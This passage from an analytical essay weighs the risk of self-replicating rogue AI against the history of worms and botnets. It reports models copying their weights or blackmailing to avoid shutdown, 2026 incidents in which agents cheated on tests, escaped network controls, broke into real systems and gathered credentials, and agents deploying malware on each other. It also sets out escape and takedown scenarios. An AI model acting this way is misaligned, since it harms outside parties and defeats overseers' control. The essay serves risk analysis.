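Kurtzer is right that nobody at Anthropic demonstrated a self-sustaining replicator on household devices. But Zhou and Freeman had presented such a replicator as a forecast and had disclosed the conditions he listed. The missing login may also be the least important simplification, because Kimwolf's operators had already taken over more than a million cheap TV boxes without AI. Anthropic's case is weaker on the step from a large model on a separate server to a small one on the devices themselves, which depends on a trend continuing and on hardware that is barely adequate.

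### Copying on instruction and copying unasked

In all these replication tests, the researchers told the agent to copy itself or built it to do so. The results are evidence about whether agents can copy themselves, but provide little evidence about whether a model would do so on its own initiative.

Air and colleagues summarise other researchers' findings on whether AI models try to copy themselves. In a 2024 study, some leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. A 2025 study found that more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled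 a group of servers and were under operational pressure.

These researchers had designed situations that gave the model a reason to copy itself, but AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It seems that models can produce this behaviour under particular conditions, but that nobody has yet observed it as a persistent aim.

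### Why researchers build and publish these systems

The builders of these systems mostly say they do this work because people need to know what AI can do before it causes harm. Air and colleagues say the harm could come from a criminal or government that releases an AI worm on purpose, or from an AI agent that replicates by itself. They think a deliberate release would be easier, because a rogue version of a leading model would also have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and find enough hardware to run them.

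The groups made different choices about what to release. Palisade published its experiment code and records of its runs. The Toronto team withheld its worm's code and parts of its method, and plans to give access only to researchers the university has vetted. It also left out improvements that would have helped the worm hide, consulted university officials and told several Canadian government bodies before publishing. Guan and colleagues accept that their work could help criminals, but decided that the benefit of preparing defences outweighed this risk. They plan to release the test network so that others can study such worms safely.

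Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that didn't require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication from its list of tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Both companies made these changes before the Toronto and Anthropic experiments.

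### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments infected a machine that the researchers didn't control. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) likewise says that Anthropic's research doesn't demonstrate a fully autonomous AI worm in the wild.

However, AI agents have broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without Internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected. Claude treated other people's computers as part of the exercise. Breaking in is only one of the steps that replication requires, but a replication test with the same mistake could have put copies on those computers. The Toronto team's outer safeguards were meant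 to prevent this kind of accident.

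## Assumptions about rogue AI, tested against this record

Claude did not copy itself in the tests that were connected to the Internet by mistake, and nobody had told it to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that no model tried to get itself out of the test environment. Many people who worry about rogue AI expect a more capable system to try. They tend to assume that an AI would try to survive even if nobody built it to, that nobody could remove it once it had spread widely, and that having no centre would make it unstoppable. Some also expect its copies to evolve resistance to removal, and the surviving copies to gain power.

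The history of worms and botnets is relevant to all five assumptions, but an AI differs from a worm in ways that sometimes help defenders and sometimes don't.

### From a leaked model to a population

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much to turn the worry about rogue AI into a specific scenario. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. The agents they tested completed only the easiest tasks.

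METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers how AI agents might spread outside human control once they are capable enough. In its scenario, someone leaks or steals a model's weights, or the model gets them out itself. Agents running on those weights earn money, perhaps through email scams, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. They spread across many hidden groups of computers, so the authorities struggle to shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this scenario, but it may still be unlikely.

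A worm doesn't need an income, because it runs on almost any machine and the owner pays for the electricity. The 122-billion-parameter model in Palisade's tests needed two GPUs that rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. A copy that earned less than its rent would stop when the rental company closed the account, even if no defender had noticed it.

To spread, a copy would have to earn more than the rent on its computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns $165 a day, pays $150 in rent and needs $300 to start another copy. It can afford a new copy every 20 days, so its spread rate b in the epidemic equation is 0.05 a day. The population would shrink if rental companies and police closed more than 5% of the accounts a day. If each copy earned $300 a day, they would have to close more than 50%. The spread rate therefore depends heavily on how good the agents are at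 making money. An agent that steals its computing power avoids the rent, but the owner may notice that an expensive processor is busy.

The largest models would be even harder to move. Sending a five-terabyte model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than four and a half days, and a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold only about an eighth of it in GPU memory.

A conventional worm can't repair itself. When defenders blocked Conficker's domain names, its creators had to write a new version. An AI agent can work out why an attack failed, write different code and try again, as the Toronto worm did. It might also plan several steps ahead, which a conventional worm can't do without its author.

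### Would an AI try to survive?

The usual argument, which Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody switches it off. Money, computing power and access to other systems are also useful for almost any goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, includes power-seeking in pursuit of long-term goals among the risks that can arise whatever an AI's developers intended.

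Worms provide almost no evidence for Omohundro's argument, which is about a system that works out that it needs to survive, because their creators programmed them to persist. Morris wrote the rule that kept some copies of his worm running, and Conficker's creators programmed it to turn off Windows updates. Avida comes closer, because its organisms evolved a behavior that nobody had designed, passing a test by not copying themselves during it. But that behavior came from selection acting on short programs, not from a program working out that it needed to survive.

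The better evidence comes from AI models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that some models in 2025 test scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These results and the copying experiments that Air and colleagues summarised show that models can act to preserve themselves when researchers set up a situation that gives them a reason to. The 2026 incidents are a different kind of evidence because they happened in tests that were not designed to find out whether a model would protect itself.

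### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the Internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An internal research model, which OpenAI didn't intend to release, was responsible for most of this.

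The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, or 22% of the set, but those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most of these agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how a model had found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in at Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

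This looks much more like a refusal to give up on a test than an attempt to survive. But some agents drifted from their own problems and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. One noted in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This part of the incident best fits Omohundro's argument, since access is useful for many goals.

The group wasn't united, though. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

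In early July, before the break-in, OpenAI repaired the system that held the message board, and the repair happened to erase the messages. By 8 July agents had set up a new board. OpenAI had restarted the tests and agents were again stuck on problems they couldn't solve alone, so they had a reason to set up a board even without any aim of preserving it. Mirai similarly reinfects a camera after a restart, because the restart removes the program but not the weak password.

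OpenAI later traced the agents' behaviour partly to training. During one training run behind the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI had first treated the incident as mainly a security problem, but its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, blamed models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a similar reason why a model might start an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company. Developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests.

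OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ordinary use but less so for a rogue copy, because those protections aren't part of the weights, and whoever or whatever started the copy would have to add them back.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's models used a connection that had been open all along. They didn't break out of anything, and Axios corrected its story to make this clear. In each case Claude's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, but it ended up attacking real organisations instead.

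In July, Anthropic thought that Claude had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic changed its mind and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. Its researchers had replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. When they edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but acted much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

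Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. It had also praised an internal research model for stopping once it recognised that its target was real, but the model kept attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped by luck.

The first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed a fourth incident. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after trying and failing to abort its task. That attempt is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was trying to survive, although Anthropic had analysed the incident only briefly. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It reported no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between agents, or attempts to evade oversight.

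Closing the connection wouldn't solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 Internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. In a simulated version of the software-package case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

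### Agents that used self-copying code on each other

One study from August 2026 did involve self-copying. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes how researchers at Anthropic started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to translate a shared program into a different programming language. The three tasks were incompatible, and the agents ended up deploying self-replicating malware against one another.

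Each agent was trying to finish its own version of the job. The agents spread malicious code as a weapon, rather than copying their own weights to stay in existence. The researchers built the conflict into the experiment, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in real use. It may not be very rare, because Anthropic says it designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already observed there. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects many more agents to share codebases and markets soon, which would give them more opportunities to interfere with each other.

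The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a narrower claim, that models sometimes take harmful steps nobody asked for in order to finish a task they were given. Anthropic had similarly said that the misbehaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, mostly consisted of pursuing a user's task by unwanted means. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* replied that this is exactly the failure researchers have worried about for decades. A much more capable model with the same habit could have a reason to avoid being switched off during a task that took months, even without a hidden goal.

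### Could anyone remove every copy?

People who think a widespread AI couldn't be removed usually picture copies on servers around the world and humans too slow to find them all. Conficker supports the idea that some copies would survive. Its makers lost control of most of it in 2009, and it still infects factory computers. But the Xerox and Morris worms were gone within days, and Conficker's infections mostly declined without an effective organised cleanup. A few surviving copies are also much less of a problem than a million.

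It isn't obvious what counts as a copy of an AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no police force could find every hard disk that holds one, but stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them on suitable hardware. Mirai's source code has similarly been public since 2016, and defenders worry about the infected devices rather than every place the code is stored. With AI, the practical aim would be to stop running copies and keep new ones from starting.

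The difficulty of removing a rogue AI would depend largely on who owns the hardware it runs on. If it needed data-centre GPUs, most of its copies would be on expensive machines whose owners watch the bills and employ technical staff, unlike the owners of cheap TV boxes. The assumption that nobody could remove a rogue AI therefore becomes more plausible as capable models need less hardware.

Zhou and Freeman add that an AI worm could carry its weights or download them again from a public website. Downloading would avoid sending large files between infected machines, but the worm would then depend on the website, much as Cryptolocker depended on its command servers. The site's operators could remove the file or investigate unusual requests for it.

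The comparison with worms fails on patching, because owners can protect against a worm by installing one patch but would have to keep up with patches in general to protect against an agent that can use newly published flaws. An agent might also react while people were removing it. Human operators have reacted to removal before, and those running GameOver Zeus could update nearly their whole botnet within a day.

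Governments would also have to find out who or what was behind an attack. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was a key need because the international response depended on it. The record suggests this can take a long time. Nobody has publicly established who wrote Conficker, though defenders managed to block its domain names without knowing.

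### Does having no centre make it unstoppable?

Zhou and Freeman's concern about a household replicator was that it would lack a centre for defenders to attack. GameOver Zeus is the closest test of that idea, and investigators did take it over. Its messages did not pass through a central point, but police and courts could act against the operators' authority, money and backup domain names.

A rogue AI without an operator would have fewer such points, but it might still have some. Copies that rented computers would need payment accounts, and copies that downloaded their weights would need somewhere to download them from. Spafford worried that too many computers ran the same software, because one flaw could then expose them all. The AI's copies would have a similar problem because they would all have the same weights, so something that reliably stopped one copy would probably stop many others.

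RAND has also studied the worst case, in which an AI has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global Internet, and a specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one.

None of the three looks dependable. According to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of the study for investors, all of them involve great uncertainty and catastrophic side effects, and could even provoke nuclear retaliation. The Internet is so distributed that shutting it down completely is nearly impossible. An AI built to fight another AI could get out of control. Hajime's author created a small version of that problem by infecting other people's devices with a worm meant to protect them,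 which only its author could direct.

Vermeer chose measures that one government could in principle take alone and quickly. Successful botnet takedowns were generally slower and relied on cooperation. The one against GameOver Zeus followed a two-year investigation and needed the help of more than ten countries, several courts and many Internet providers. So the weakness of emergency measures doesn't show that slower cooperation would fail, but the record doesn't show that cooperation would be quick enough either. The Conficker Working Group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block domain names, even though the worm's code revealed in advance what it would do.

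### Would the copies evolve?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that natural selection will shape AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its characteristics and differs in how well it spreads, and that AI systems will meet these conditions. He concluded that selfish systems would tend to do better than ones that put people's interests first.

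The selection argument has the same problem for escaped copies of an AI as for malware. Copies of a set of weights are normally identical, so selection has no variation to act on.

Cleanup can seem to produce resistance even when nothing is evolving. Suppose a worm has infected a million machines and stopped spreading. Owners clean 990,000 of them at a rate of 10% a day and the other 10,000 at 5%. After 92 days, about 100 infected machines are left in each group. The infections that are hard to remove have gone from 1% of the total to half of it, even though the worm hasn't changed and 99.98% of all infections are gone. Something like this probably happened with Conficker, whose remaining infections are in places where cleanup is slow.

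An AI population would have sources of variation that a worm lacks. In Anthropic's experiments, copies left notes that helped later generations, and the Toronto worm's agent rewrote some of its own code. These changes resemble the updates botnet operators sent more than they resemble random mutation, except that no person has to write them. A system that could improve itself deliberately wouldn't need evolution, and could change much faster. Selection would still have some effect, because copies that were harder for people to detect would last longer, whether or not any agent had intended it.

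Hendrycks was mostly concerned with a different kind of selection, in which companies and armies compete and keep choosing the AI systems that serve them best. The history of malware fits this version better. Mirai's many operators changed its code, dropped what didn't work and removed their rivals' versions from devices, with much of the selection driven by the market for attacks.

Training is also a form of selection, and may be the most important one at present. Agents at OpenAI that cheated successfully got higher scores, and training had reinforced cheating before the July tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

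### Would the survivors gain power?

In METR's scenario, survival leads to power because each copy can earn money to buy more copies. Grey and Segerie describe a possible outcome in which advanced systems permanently take control from humanity.

How long a worm or botnet survived had little to do with how much power it gave its operators. Conficker has lasted for 18 years, but as far as anyone knows, its operators made money from it for only a few weeks. GameOver Zeus's operators stole more than $100 million from people in the United States in under three years, and the botnet collapsed when they lost control of it. The power belonged to people who could give orders to the infected machines and had some use for them, and without those people even a large number of copies was mostly a nuisance.

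The comparison with AI is weakest here. An AI agent could in principle act as its own operator, so cutting a command channel wouldn't necessarily leave its copies idle. Those copies could also do much more than infected cameras, which can send a lot of junk traffic. With enough hardware, a thousand copies of a capable model could do a thousand people's work. The agents that gathered login details in July 2026 were already acquiring access they had no immediate use for, although they lost it when OpenAI stopped the tests.

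Copies of one model might not work together as a single actor, however. The three agents in Anthropic's August study were instances of the same model, and they attacked each other because their tasks conflicted. OpenAI's agents cooperated more but still got in each other's way, and one complained that another group was blocking its queue and ignoring requests to pause. A rogue population would also have human rivals. Mirai's operators routinely removed competing programs from the devices they took over, and they would have no reason to leave an AI running there.

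An AI could also survive with fairly ordinary skills. Many people could learn to rent a server and pay for it every month, but very few of them could take on a government. An AI that kept itself running would have shown only that it could keep a server. The worry is more serious for systems that are already better than human experts at hacking, business or persuasion, and these might be dangerous even without replicating.

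### Is the history reassuring?

In the Engadget feature *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". The case for reassurance can go further. Defenders have already faced opponents who could plan and adapt, because people ran the botnets. Skilled staff repaired GameOver Zeus every time researchers found a weakness, and defenders still defeated it. Defenders have also coped with programs that nobody controlled, that had no centre and that spread to millions of machines. A rogue AI would have most of the same weaknesses, and it would also be large, slow to copy and expensive to run. Defenders can also use AI to find and patch flaws before anyone else finds them.

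People who find this history misleading can argue that it depended on human limits an AI might not share. GameOver Zeus may have employed about 50 people, who slept, argued over money, had to worry about arrest, and needed the Internet and the banks to keep working so they could keep stealing. An AI population could have thousands of workers adapting on different machines at once, and might have no stake in keeping the Internet or the banks running. OpenAI expects attackers who use AI to work faster, on a larger scale and with better coordination than human attackers.

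A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is small. If each of ten outbreaks had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, all ten would still end without one about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Grey and Segerie point out that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so a history written by survivors can't contain one.

People who consider this history misleading seem right that past outcomes are weak evidence about the worst case. But those who find it reassuring have the stronger argument about mechanisms. Patching, cooperative owners and control of scarce resources stopped earlier programs for reasons that would still apply to an AI, at least while it needs expensive hardware. The two sides disagree mainly about how long an AI will need that hardware, and about whether it can find new ways into computers faster than their owners can close them.
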